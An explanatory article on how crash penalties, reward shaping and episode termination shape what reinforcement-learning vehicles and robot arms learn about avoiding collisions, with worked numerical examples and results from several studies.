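# Crash penalties in reinforcement learning for real-world collision avoidance

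## What is a crash penalty, and how does a learning agent use it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Researchers use it to train robots, drones and cars, mostly in simulators and sometimes on the machines themselves. A vehicle that learns this way will hit things, especially early on, so designers usually teach it to avoid collisions by subtracting points from its score for each one. This subtraction is called the crash penalty, and the designer chooses its size, C.

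The vehicle has to learn how to respond to walls through training, because the crash penalty is just a number and doesn't specify when to brake or where to steer.

### The basic terms, and an example car

At each step, the learner, called an agent, has a description of its situation (the state), picks an action, and receives a new state and a single number (the reward). The agent picks actions using a rule called a policy, which maps states to actions, and it learns by changing that rule. An episode is one run from a starting position to some end, after which the vehicle goes back to a starting position.

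Research groups build and race cars one-tenth the size of real ones under the names RoboRacer and F1TENTH. *Advancing Autonomous Racing* (2025), a survey of the platform, covers its use in simulation and on real tracks. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) trained one of these cars directly on an indoor course. The state is the last three sets of sensor readings, including distances from a laser scanner (LiDAR), and the action is a commanded speed and a steering angle.

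The example car has a simpler reward, which depends only on its speed and whether it hits a wall. Its controller picks a command at each step, ten times a second. A step at full speed earns 1, a step at rest earns 0, and hitting a wall earns minus C.

The agent's aim is to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward. For a car that might drive indefinitely this sum has no limit, so designers shrink later rewards by a discount factor, γ (gamma), a number below 1. Each further step of delay multiplies the reward by γ once more. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.99 if it comes one step later and as 0.9801 if it comes two steps later. Driving at full speed forever then has a finite worth, G. Everything after the first step is the same endless drive seen one step later, so G = 1 + 0.99G, and

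G = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

A car that stays parked forever is worth 0.

Half of that 100 comes from the first 69 steps, or about seven seconds. Rewards a minute away count for about a quarter of one per cent of their undiscounted value. How much time a discount factor covers depends on how long a step lasts. Honda and colleagues' car also uses 0.99 but acts twenty times a second, so the same discount factor covers only half as much time.

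A value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. Q(state, action) is more useful for choosing between actions. It gives the expected return from taking that action now and the best available actions afterwards. An agent with accurate Q values can pick the action with the highest value without further planning.

### How the penalty travels back from the wall

Q-learning is a standard method for estimating these values from experience. After every step the learner computes a target, y, and moves its old estimate for the action it took toward that target:

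y = r + γ(1 − c) max Q(next)

Here r is the reward just received, and max Q(next) is the highest current estimate among the actions available in the next state. The termination signal, c, is 1 if no further reward follows this step and 0 otherwise. When c is 1, the second term is zero and the target is just r. Otherwise the target also includes the learner's own estimate of what comes next, which is called bootstrapping.

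Suppose the example car is heading for a wall, with C = 10 and a full speed of 3 metres per second, so it covers 30 centimetres per step. At 90 centimetres from the wall, it can still brake in time. At 60 and 30 centimetres, the floor is too slippery, and the car slides on at full speed whatever the command. All estimates start at 0, and for simplicity the learner completely replaces each old estimate with the new target.

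| Distance from the wall | r | c | max Q(next) | Target y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | −10 | 1 | drops out | −10 |
| 60 cm | 1 | 0 | −10 | 1 + 0.99 × (−10) = −8.9 |
| 90 cm, driving on | 1 | 0 | −8.9 | 1 + 0.99 × (−8.9) = −7.81 |

The update at 30 centimetres is the only one that contains the penalty as a reward. At 60, the car receives a reward of 1, and its estimate turns negative only because the estimate at 30 is already negative. The update at 90 works the same way, but the car's behaviour changes here because it can brake instead. Braking leads at worst to a parked car, worth 0, which is better than the −7.81 estimated for driving on. If the car can stop, turn round and get going again after 20 steps without reward, braking is worth 0.99²⁰ × 100, or about 82.

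At 60 and 30 centimetres, the car has not crashed yet, but no action can prevent a crash. Positions like these are irrecoverable states. Learning their values matters because the estimate at 90 centimetres depends on them, even though they cannot help the car once it is in those states.

If the learner updates once per step, in the order in which it drives, the car crashes three times and brakes on its fourth approach. The first crash makes only the estimate at 30 centimetres negative, the second carries the penalty back to 60, and the third carries it to 90. Three crashes is an optimistic count, because the target uses the *highest* next estimate. If one command at 30 centimetres is still untried, the update at 60 uses that command's initial 0 instead of the −10. Learners also usually move an estimate only part of the way toward each target. At a tenth of the way per update, the first crash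 shifts the estimate at 30 centimetres from 0 to −1, and it takes 22 such updates to get past −9.

The agent does not need a new crash for each update. Honda and colleagues use a replay buffer, a common method that stores past steps so that the agent can learn from them repeatedly. They also use neural networks instead of a table, so a collision at one wall changes the estimates near similar walls. Discounting reduces the penalty only slightly over braking distances. Ten steps before impact, or one second, the penalty still counts for 90 per cent of C.

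### Where the number comes from

In practice, a crash penalty comes from the designer, since a physical wall does not produce a number such as −10 when the agent hits it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a theoretical paper on which goals a reward can express, describes a designer who has preferences about what should happen and gives the agent a signal that reflects them. Textbook accounts instead treat the reward as coming from the environment. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the usual assumption, that the environment "also emits" a bounded reward at each time-step.

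In a simulator, that signal is a few lines of code:

```
if car_touches_wall:
    reward = -C
    terminated = True
```

The simulator already computes the position of every object, so checking for contact takes almost no extra computation. MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, a documentation page for a driving simulator, lists the crash penalty as a configuration value, so users can change it by editing one number. The default is 5.0, so a crash gives the learner a reward of −5.0 at the end of the episode, while reaching the destination gives 10.0.

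On hardware, each of those lines has to be implemented another way. Honda and colleagues build a small map of occupied space from the laser readings, and their program registers a collision when the car's own position shows as occupied for three steps in a row. It then subtracts a penalty from the reward, proportional to the car's speed just before impact. The program cannot return the car to a starting position by resetting a variable, so a separate controller (a recovery policy) reverses it away from the wall.

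### Trigger, size and what happens next

The short piece of code makes three decisions at once, and designers can make each of them differently.

The trigger is the event that sets off the penalty. *RLPP* (2025), a paper on racing small-scale cars, uses a penalty of 1 for contact with the track boundary during training in the F1TENTH simulator. According to Emerge Lab's documentation, the PufferDrive simulator has separate default penalties of 0.5 for hitting another road user and 0.2 for running over the edge of the road.

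The size of a crash penalty means little by itself. For the example car, a penalty of 10 equals the reward for ten steps, or one second, of full-speed driving. If full speed earned a reward of only 0.1 per step, the same penalty would equal the reward for ten seconds. Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant does not change the best policy, so readers cannot interpret a penalty of −5 or −100 in a published reward function without knowing what other rewards the agent can receive.

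The last decision is what to tell the learner about the time after the crash. MetaDrive ends the episode. In MetaUrban, a simulator of urban spaces, the episode continues and the agent gets −1 at every time step in which it is in collision, according to the documentation page *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*. Because the −1 repeats, it can add up to a larger penalty than a single −5. At the example car's settings, three seconds of scraping along a wall would bring a total discounted penalty of about 26.

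Whether a crash cuts off future value is a separate decision from the size of the penalty, but one variable often triggers both the penalty and the cutoff. In the conventional update that Honda and colleagues describe and then criticise, the collision flag switches on the penalty inside r and also serves as c, which switches off all future value. The agent therefore loses the reward it would have earned after the crash, in addition to receiving the penalty C.

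Episodes can also end without a failure. In *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2025), a training run stops when the car collides, fails to make progress for five steps, or reaches 3,000 steps. The 3,000-step limit is a time-out, and the car may be driving well when it gets there. If the example car is driving well and its estimates are accurate, the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If the program sets c to 1 because the episode is over, the target is 1. This in effect penalizes good driving by 99 points, nearly ten times the penalty for a crash.

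Gym, a widely used programming interface between learners and simulators, gave users a single "done" flag for both true terminations and time limits, and recorded the distinction in a separate field. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that many implementations overlooked that field and treated the two alike. Gym's successor, Gymnasium, returns two flags, and the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives the corrected learning target, which drops the estimate of future reward only after a true termination. The reasoning goes back to *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018), which argued that a learner should keep bootstrapping when a time limit exists only for convenience in training. If the limit is part of the task, the paper recommends including the remaining time in the state instead.

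The size of a published crash penalty is not enough to tell a reader what the penalty does. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) closely examined ten papers for four items: the reward function, the termination conditions, the discount factor and the duration of a time step. One paper described all four thoroughly, and they had to write to the researchers about the other nine.

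### True reward and shaping reward

Many reward functions penalise driving near a wall as well as crashing, although only the crash is in itself an outcome that the designer wants to avoid. Knox and colleagues distinguish true reward, which measures the outcomes the designer cares about, from shaping reward, which is added to encourage behaviour likely to lead to desired outcomes, usually to make learning faster. They advise designers to specify how to measure outcomes and to leave out how to achieve them.

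The three updates above show why shaping is attractive. If the example car also lost 0.5 for every step within half a metre of a wall, it would get a warning before any impact, and the learner would not have to carry all its information back from the crash step by step. But the extra penalty also changes what the agent is maximising. For example, the car might be able to drive two lines without ever crashing, a fast one that stays within half a metre of the wall all the way round the track and a wider one on which it manages only 60 per cent of full speed. In true reward, the fast line is worth 100 and the wide one 60. The shaping term lowers the fast line to 50, so a learner that maximises the shaped reward perfectly will pick the slower line.

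Something similar happened in a racing study by Jaritz and colleagues, quoted by Knox and colleagues, that rewarded staying near the centre of the track. The researchers named this reward as one reason their cars did not find the best trajectories. Of the 19 papers on autonomous driving in the review, 13 clearly used shaping, for instance by rewarding distance from other vehicles or discouraging lane changes, and two more arguably did. Counting them required judgement because hardly any papers label which reward terms are shaping. Among the ten papers that the reviewers examined closely, eight had clearly shaped rewards. None of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed a guarantee that the shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, although methods with such a guarantee exist, the best known being potential-based shaping.

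The reward in *RLPP* uses both kinds of penalty. It penalizes lateral deviation, pointing the wrong way and touching the boundary, and only the last of these measures a crash. Training also scales the penalties with the positive rewards, so deviations reduce the reward less at the start and the car has more freedom to move while it is still driving badly. This scaling helps the car learn, but it means that even the collision penalty has no fixed size during training.

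The crash penalty C is itself true reward if it expresses how bad a crash is compared with the other things the reward counts, but designers often don't set it that way. Eight research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the trained vehicle behaved acceptably. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) still describes trial and error as common among expert practitioners. A value of C chosen this way may reflect the learning algorithm and the length of the training runs as much as any view about collisions, and there is no particular reason to expect it to suit another car.

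## What forms do designers give the penalty?

The example car loses the same amount, C, at the moment of contact in every crash. Designers also scale the loss by impact speed, repeat it for every step in contact, or start subtracting points before contact. These choices determine which crashes count as worse and how early in an approach the reward starts to fall.

### A fixed sum at contact

The fixed form is the simplest, and Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, cite a dozen driving systems that use it:

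r = −C if the car collides, and 0 otherwise.

MetaDrive's default penalty, half the size of the reward for arriving, is of this kind.

*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve rewards for training cars in CARLA, a driving simulator. One of them, from an earlier system called TIRL-SAC, contains only a crash penalty, giving −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. On the test routes, cars trained on it averaged 0.45 km/h, covered about a metre and a half per run and never reached a destination. Parking earns 0, the highest score this reward allows, and reducing the penalty to 0.01 would not change that.

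A fixed penalty also doesn't depend on what the car hit or how hard. Two systems in the 2024 review subtract different amounts for different kinds of road user. Two others base the penalty on the damage the simulator computes, which is extremely difficult to calculate for a real crash.

### A sum scaled by speed or harm

Impact speed is easier to measure than damage. One formula that Abouelazm and colleagues report is

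r = −x(v² + 0.5),

where v is the car's speed at impact and x is a weight. Honda and colleagues' small racing car loses an amount proportional to v instead. Suppose a designer sets each rule so that the example car loses 10 for hitting a wall at its full speed of 3 metres per second. Slower crashes then cost very different amounts:

| Penalty rule | 3 m/s | 1 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10 | 10 | 10 |
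| Proportional to v | 10 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Proportional to v² + 0.5 | 10 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Proportional to v² | 10 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The car receives a reward of 1 for a step at full speed, so under the last rule the penalties for ten gentle bumps only cancel the reward for one such step. Adding 0.5 to the penalty keeps it from falling almost to zero when the car hits something slowly.

Scaling is most useful when a crash is already unavoidable, because a fixed C does not make a soft impact any better than a hard one. Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025), in *How to Brake?*, studied a case like this with three simulated vehicles in a line. The first brakes as hard as it can, and the last does the same after a communication delay. If the middle vehicle also brakes as hard as it can, the one behind may run into it. The middle vehicle learns how to brake, and for each pair that collides it receives

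r = −k(Δv)²,

where Δv is the difference in speed at impact and k is a weight. The formula comes from a measure of harm. When vehicles A and B collide, the harm to A is (Δv)² times B's share of their combined mass. For a 4.5-tonne and a 5.5-tonne vehicle with a speed difference of 4 metres per second, the harm is 0.55 × 16 = 8.8 to the lighter one and 0.45 × 16 = 7.2 to the heavier one. The two always add up to (Δv)², so a penalty on their total harm needs only the speeds.

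The learned policies caused less harm on average than the best constant deceleration at every total starting distance in the comparison. Their manoeuvres differed. In one scenario, a policy trained with the PPO algorithm first sped up, away from the vehicle behind, and then braked hard, while a policy trained on the same reward with the SAC algorithm slowed down almost throughout.

### A sum for every step in contact

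MetaUrban's −1 per step is a penalty of this kind. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) uses the same form for a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target past two pillars. The arm loses 0.2 for every step in which its tip is inside a pillar. On every step it also loses 0.05 plus its distance from the target in metres, and it gains 5 on arrival.

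The pillars in this simulator have no solid body, so the arm can pass through them. A pillar is 6 cm thick and the tip moves about 5 cm per step at full speed, so crossing one at that speed takes one or two steps and incurs a total penalty of 0.2 to 0.4, less than a tenth of the arrival bonus. Moving faster lowers the total penalty because the tip spends fewer steps inside the pillar. A penalty scaled by speed has the opposite effect.

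### Losses before contact

The penalties above are all zero until something touches. Many designers add a loss for coming close as well. For each pillar, Hao's full reward subtracts

1.5 × ((8 − d)/8)²

at every step in which the tip is less than 8 cm from the surface, where d is the horizontal distance in centimetres. At the surface this comes to 1.5 per step, more than seven times the contact penalty. Even at 4.8 cm it is 0.24, which is still more than the 0.2 for contact.

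A penalty can also be based on time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. Unlike distance alone, this measure accounts for how the vehicle is moving. A car 3 metres from a wall has one second left at 3 metres per second and ten seconds at 0.3 metres per second. Abouelazm and colleagues describe penalties that begin when this time falls below a threshold and grow as it shrinks. They prefer this measure to distance because a vehicle with little time left must respond immediately, while one that is only close to an obstacle may not need to. The designer has to exclude vehicles that are moving apart, since their negative closing speed gives a negative time, which is below any threshold.

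Wang and colleagues use both measures and pass each through a function that keeps it between 0 and 1. Before weighting, the penalty for closeness is therefore at most 2 per step for each pair of vehicles. The penalty for a collision has no such limit and grows with the speed difference.

Designers can also penalise a predicted collision. *REAP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a car to park using camera images. Each action sets the car's path for the next half-second, and the simulator checks this path against a map of obstacles. The penalty depends on the share of the path's length that is in collision. A path that is blocked for 80 per cent of its length therefore receives a larger penalty than one that is blocked for 20 per cent, whereas a fixed penalty would be the same for both.

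The same reward includes a penalty for losing clearance. Each position's clearance score is the square root of the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres, capped at 1. For each movement, the car receives the lowest score along its path minus the score at the start. A car that moves steadily from a metre away to 10 cm away loses 1 − √0.1, or about 0.68, before weighting. Staying there adds no further penalty. This matters because the narrowest parking slot the researchers used leaves the car about 10 cm on each side, and Hao's form of penalty would deduct points for every step the car spent in such a slot.

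Li and colleagues give no weights for these terms, so readers cannot compare them with the reward for parking successfully. In simulated tests on standard slots, the car crashed in 23 of 200 attempts (11.5 per cent) with both terms, 30 (15.0 per cent) without the predictive term and 33 (16.5 per cent) without the clearance term. Differences of this size could be chance. The clearance term had a clearer effect on successful parking, which fell from 83.5 per cent of attempts with it to 73.5 per cent without it. A real car trained with both terms crashed in 17 of 100 attempts, but the researchers did not test a real car trained without them, so the hardware trials do not show what either term contributed.

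### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Losses for closeness can change which behaviour scores best, as with the example car's fast and wide lines. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add feedback without this side effect. In their method, potential-based shaping, the designer assigns each state a number, Φ(state), called its potential. At every step, the agent receives an additional reward of

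F = γΦ(next) − Φ(current).

If the potential is low near walls, the car loses points as it approaches one and gets them back as it leaves.

Adding up these rewards shows why the best policy stays the same. Over three steps, from state s₀ to state s₃, the discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and last states appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel in a telescoping sum. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the run never ends and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. The second depends only on where the car starts, which the policy cannot change. Every policy's return from that start therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays best. The same holds for a choice in the middle of a run, because Q falls by Φ(current) for every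 available action.

If the run ends after T steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not vanish, and the car's behaviour affects when and where the run ends. The designer has to set the potential Φ to zero in every terminal state to remove this term.

For example, suppose the potential measures progress along a track and is 20 near the end. The car is stationary at that point, next to a wall, with C = 10. For simplicity, it can either hit the wall now or stay parked forever. While parked, it receives 0.99 × 20 − 20 = −0.2 at every step, for a discounted total of −20.

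| Reward | Hit the wall | Stay parked |
|---|---|---|
| Without shaping | −10 | 0 |
| With shaping, potential of 20 after the crash | −10 + 19.8 − 20 = −10.2 | −20 |
| With shaping, potential of 0 after the crash | −10 + 0 − 20 = −30 | −20 |

Crashing is better than parking in the second row, but parking is better by 10 in the third, the same margin as without shaping. The mistake is easy to make because the car still has a position after the crash, and a program that calculates the potential from position will keep using it. At a time-out, where the learner keeps bootstrapping, the potential keeps its normal value.

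Hao notes that, without further assumptions about the task, only potential-based shaping has this guarantee. Li and colleagues' clearance term does not qualify, even though it subtracts one score from another as a difference in potential does. It uses the lowest score along the movement, including the starting point, so it can never be positive. The car loses points as it approaches an obstacle and does not regain them as it moves away.

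### The doorway problem

An ordinary proximity penalty can keep a robot from going through a gap it could pass through safely. Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching the next room and nothing for speed. The doorway is 80 cm wide and the robot 40 cm, so it has 20 cm to spare on each side and, in this example, never touches the frame. It gets a penalty of 0.5 for every step it spends within half a metre of a wall, and getting through takes 30 such steps. With γ = 0.99, these penalties add up to about 13.0, while the reward for arriving, 30 steps away, is worth about 7.4, so going through has a return of −5.6. If the robot waits outside, more than half a metre from any wall, its return is 0, so the best policy is to stay there.

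With potential-based shaping, the designer could instead give every position within half a metre of a wall a potential of −5. The robot then loses 4.95 on entering the zone, gains 0.05 for each step it stays inside, and gets 5 back when it leaves. After discounting, these amounts cancel exactly. The trip is worth 7.4, the same as without shaping, and the robot goes through. The robot still gets an immediate signal whenever it moves close to a wall.

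Reducing the proximity penalty to 0.1 per step would also solve the problem for this doorway, but a longer passage or a smaller reward for arriving could bring it back. A penalty based on time to collision might avoid the problem, because a robot driving straight through isn't on course to hit the frame.

Some learned policies fail in a similar way. When Hao doubled the weight of the proximity term from 1.5 to 3, the arm did not learn to reach its target in three of ten training runs. Huang and colleagues tested an earlier reward, LORD, that penalises scenes for resembling a written description of danger. Cars trained on it averaged 0.36 km/h on the test routes and never reached a destination. Although this penalty is available at every step, the cars ended up almost stationary, much like those that received −1 only at a collision.

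Sometimes the designer wants the robot to keep its distance from obstacles, for instance because their exact size isn't known in advance. A penalty that changes the best policy is then useful, and potential-based shaping is unsuitable because it leaves that policy unchanged.

### A potential field around two pillars

Hao's experiment tests a penalty of this kind. The proximity term is called an artificial potential field, after an older method for steering robot arms around obstacles. At each step, the term subtracts the value of the field from the arm's reward, rather than the change in that value, so it is not potential-based shaping despite its name.

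The arm cannot observe the pillars. It can learn their usual positions through training because these are the same in every episode, but each pillar drifts by up to 15 mm and its radius is hidden. Hao trained the arm on pillars with a radius of 30 mm and then tested it on thicker ones, up to 55 mm. The comparison includes three versions without the field, one with the normal contact penalty and two with penalties 25 and 50 times as large. The versions with the normal penalty had 30 training runs each, and those with larger penalties had ten each. The last three columns give the percentage of test episodes in which the arm reached its target without touching a pillar.

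| Reward | Closest distance, 30 mm pillars | 30 mm | 40 mm | 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact penalty 0.2, no field | 9.6 mm | 92.5 | 32.9 | 9.5 |
| Contact penalty 5, no field | 9.9 mm | 94.8 | 24.4 | 8.8 |
| Contact penalty 10, no field | 17.3 mm | 90.2 | 55.6 | 18.0 |
| Contact penalty 0.2, with field | 47.9 mm | 94.3 | 94.3 | 89.4 |

The field makes no significant difference to this percentage on pillars of the training size. It does make a difference on thicker pillars, because the arm follows the same path whatever the pillar's radius, and the field has made that path wider.

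The larger contact penalties are an important control. At 5, a single step inside a pillar cancels the reward for arriving, so the arm no longer gains by taking the shortcut. The path still stays about a centimetre from the surface. Hao attributes this to the contact penalty being zero everywhere outside the pillar, while the per-step penalty favours the shortest route. This is exactly true only if the pillars are stationary. Because they drift, a path that almost touches them will sometimes hit, and a large enough penalty should push the arm outward by an amount related to the drift. The results at 10 are consistent with this, although only three of the ten runs kept more than 20 mm away. Hao did not test larger penalties, which might produce a wider margin. The field lets the designer encourage a wider margin more directly.

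The field also sped up learning. Half of the runs with it had stopped colliding for good by the first check, at 15,000 steps. Without it, the median time to stop was 127,500 steps, counting runs that never stopped as stopping at the end of training.

Keeping this margin makes the arm's path about 19 per cent longer and reduces the share of targets it reaches, which at the end of training was 93.5 per cent with the field and 99.0 per cent without it. The surfaces of the two pillars are only 64 mm apart, which leaves no room for a clearance of 48 mm on both sides, so at least some of the learned paths must go around the pair instead of between them.

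These results give little evidence of what a real arm would do, because the simulation checks only the tip of the arm for collisions, and a real pillar would stop the arm or damage it. Hao makes no claim about safety on hardware.

### A collision penalty of zero

In DriveVLM-RL, a collision normally replaces the step's reward with a large negative number. Huang and colleagues set that number to zero in an experiment to find out whether the rest of their reward could teach a car to avoid crashes. An ordinary step earns between 0 and 1, depending on the car's speed, lane position, heading and stability. The target speed depends on how dangerous the scene looks. One model compares an overhead image with two fixed sentences, one about a clear road and one about two cars that have collided. When the front camera shows a pedestrian, a cyclist or another hazard, a second model describes the risk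 in words, and the target speed can fall further.

The car trained without the penalty still did about as well on the test routes. It reached its destination in 50 per cent of runs, compared with 57 per cent for the version trained with the penalty. That is a difference of two runs out of 30, with three trained cars of each version tested on ten routes. Both versions averaged 0.20 collisions per run.

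During training, hitting another vehicle still ended the episode, so the car lost its later rewards. The fixed sentence about collided cars also stayed in the reward, which gave the learner some information about crashes.

Collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles are a better test, because this experiment neither penalised them nor ended the episode when they happened. Near the end of training, 27 per cent of DriveVLM-RL's episodes included at least one, compared with 33 per cent for ChatScene, a reward for smooth driving that does not describe hazards. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that their signal protects vulnerable road users without a penalty. But the ChatScene cars also drove further, at 1,390 metres per episode compared with 865, so they had more opportunities to hit someone. Per kilometre, DriveVLM-RL probably had no advantage. Each reward also had only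 three training runs, so the difference between 27 and 33 per cent is uncertain.

The dense signal may have helped the car to drive and to slow down before some impacts, but it did not replace a penalty for hitting people. The experiment's cars all drove in CARLA, where the policy receives an overhead map based on the simulator's own object labels. A real car would have to estimate that map from its sensors. The researchers also computed their reward for a recorded drive by a full-size vehicle that their policy was not controlling, and the reward responded to an obstacle much as it had in simulation.

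## What does ending the episode at a crash teach the agent?

A DriveVLM-RL car that hit another vehicle lost its later rewards even when the collision penalty was set to zero. The example car illustrates how large such a loss can be. When it is 90 centimetres from the wall, braking and turning round is worth about 82, while driving on is worth −7.81 with C = 10. With C = 0, driving on earns a reward of 1 for each of the two steps before impact and nothing afterwards, so it is worth 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99. Removing the penalty only narrows the gap between the two choices from about 90 to about 80.

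Most of what the example car loses in a crash is future reward, a loss called the termination cost. Let W be the value of continuing from the state after the crash. The return from the moment of impact is −C + γW if the episode continues and −C if it ends, so the termination cost is γW. For this car, W is at most 100, so the termination cost is at most 99.

Ending the episode at a crash deters the car only when it could collect more reward by not crashing. In a dead end where the car can brake but not turn round, braking leaves it parked, which has a value of 0. With no crash penalty (C = 0), hitting the wall is better because the car collects a reward of 1.99 on the way. Braking becomes the better choice when the penalty exceeds about 2.03.

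### When crashing is the better choice

W can also be negative, and then ending the episode is a benefit. This happens easily, because designers often subtract a little at every step to make a robot hurry. Suppose the example car now loses 0.1 at every step, whatever it does, and earns nothing. Surviving forever is worth

−0.1/(1 − 0.99) = −10.

If a crash ends the episode and the crash penalty C is 5, crashing immediately is worth −5. Crashing after n steps is worth −10 + 5 × 0.99ⁿ, which falls toward −10 as n grows, so the best policy is to hit the nearest wall as soon as possible.

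In general, let V be the best return the agent can expect if it avoids the crash. It prefers a crash that ends the episode when −C > V, or

C < −V.

If every step earns the same reward r forever, the value of continuing, V, is r/(1 − γ). If r is positive, crashing is worse than continuing, however small the penalty. With r = −0.1 and γ = 0.99, V is −10, so the agent gets a higher return by crashing whenever the penalty is below 10.

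A reward for finishing the task helps only if the goal is close enough. Suppose the car also gets 10 for reaching a goal n steps away, which ends the episode. Driving there is worth −10 + 20 × 0.99ⁿ. If the goal is 138 steps away or more, this is below −5, so crashing gives the higher return. Crashing looks even better to an agent that has not yet learned to reach the goal, because its estimates don't include the 10. This could explain why Hao made collisions non-terminal after preliminary runs in which the arm, trained without the potential field, ended up colliding in every episode.

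*X-NavDP* (2026), a system for robot navigation, subtracts 0.025 from the reward at every simulator step. It also penalises collisions but does not end the episode when they happen, so a robot cannot escape the step penalty by hitting something. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) warns that earlier work had not sufficiently emphasised the danger of combining termination with negative rewards. It recommends either a penalty on the final step or a bonus for every step before it.

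The effect can also make an algorithm look more capable than it is. In imitation learning, a program works out a reward from demonstrations, and the sign of that reward may have little to do with the task. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests, includes two tasks in which an agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns 1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm that gives every state a negative reward will do well on the second task without learning anything from the demonstrations. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports a similar result in simple environments, where agents with a negative reward that contained no information from demonstrations still completed the task, because completing it stopped the reward.

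### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding the same number to every reward does not change the best policy if episodes never end, because every policy gains the same amount. But if a crash can end the episode, a policy that survives longer receives the added number more times.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a general version of this in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They study theoretical agents that maximise reward with unlimited computation, and define death as the point after which an agent receives no more observations or rewards. For such an agent, death is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always 0. An agent that knows its environment will therefore avoid certain, immediate death if rewards are never negative and some action has a value above 0. If all rewards are negative, it will choose death whenever an action leads there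 with certainty. Shifting the reward range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore changes death from the worst outcome to the best.

Martin and colleagues also consider an agent that has to learn about its environment. It can never observe its own death, so each time it survives a risk, it becomes more confident that the environment is safe. A simulated car avoids this problem because a crash ends only the episode, and the learner keeps the last step and starts another run.

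The usual repair for negative step rewards is an alive bonus, a constant reward b for every step before the episode ends. If the crash comes after n such steps, the bonuses add up to

b(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) = b/(1 − γ) − γⁿ × b/(1 − γ).

The first term is the same whatever the agent does. The second equals what a penalty of b/(1 − γ) at the crash would subtract. So if only crashes end the episode, an alive bonus of 0.3 with γ = 0.99 has the same effect on the best policy as raising C by 30. For the car that loses 0.1 per step, this bonus raises the value of surviving to 20, while crashing is still worth −5. With C = 5, any bonus above 0.05 would make surviving better than crashing.

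If reaching the goal also ends the episode, the bonus acts as a penalty for arriving. With a bonus of 0.3, the car receives a net reward of 0.2 per step, which gives a return of 20 if it never arrives. Arriving gives a reward of 10 but ends the per-step rewards, so the car does best by avoiding both the wall and the goal.

Alive bonuses are common for legged robots, where a fall usually ends the episode. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots, adds a constant survival reward to discourage early termination and keep the total reward positive. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated two-legged walker. It excluded the bonus when scoring the resulting policies, and the bonus of 1 did clearly better than the other two. The study reports that when the bonus is too large, the learner collects it and neglects the rest of the reward.

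### What goes wrong when software confuses a crash with a time-out

The termination cost depends on the learner's estimate of future reward, so errors in that estimate change how strongly a crash deters the agent. Counting time-outs as terminations is one source of error, since it lowers the example car's target from 100 to 1 at the last step. The car's sensors don't show how much time is left, so the learner cannot tell this step from any other step of good driving and averages the two targets. If episodes last T steps, one target in T leaves out the future, and the learned value of driving at full speed settles where

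V = 1 + 0.99 × (1 − 1/T) × V.

| Episode limit | Learned value of driving well |
|---|---|
| 100 steps (10 seconds) | 50.3 |
| 300 steps (30 seconds) | 75.2 |
| 3,000 steps (5 minutes) | 96.8 |
| Any limit, with correct targets | 100 |

With ten-second episodes, the future reward the car loses when a crash ends the episode is therefore about half the true loss. A crash now lowers the car's total reward by roughly 50 points less, even though the crash penalty has not changed.

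The opposite error, treating a crash as a time-out, is more harmful. The learner then adds its discounted value estimate for the state after the crash to the crash penalty. If that estimate is 100, like those for nearby states with good driving, the target for a crash with C = 10 is −10 + 0.99 × 100 = 89, so driving into the wall is rated almost as highly as driving past it. More training may not correct this, because the program resets the car after each crash and the learner gets no data on what would follow.

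*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* tested the correct handling of time-outs on several simulated tasks. A one-legged robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps when its learner kept bootstrapping at time-outs. In another task, an agent had to find its way through a grid, with a penalty of 1 per step and a limit of 200 steps. When time-outs counted as terminations, learning became much worse as the replay buffer grew. The paper attributes this to time-outs happening at different places as the agent's behaviour changes, which makes the time-outs stored in the buffer misleading. When the learner bootstrapped at time-outs, buffer size made almost no difference.

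When a task has a real deadline, an agent that knows the remaining time has good reason to take more risks near the end. The same paper illustrates this with a vehicle stuck in a queue, nine places from its exit. At each step, waiting has a 50 per cent chance of moving it forward one place. Overtaking has an 80 per cent chance of doing so, but also a 10 per cent chance of a collision that ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit, so a collision matters only because it removes the chance of earning that reward.

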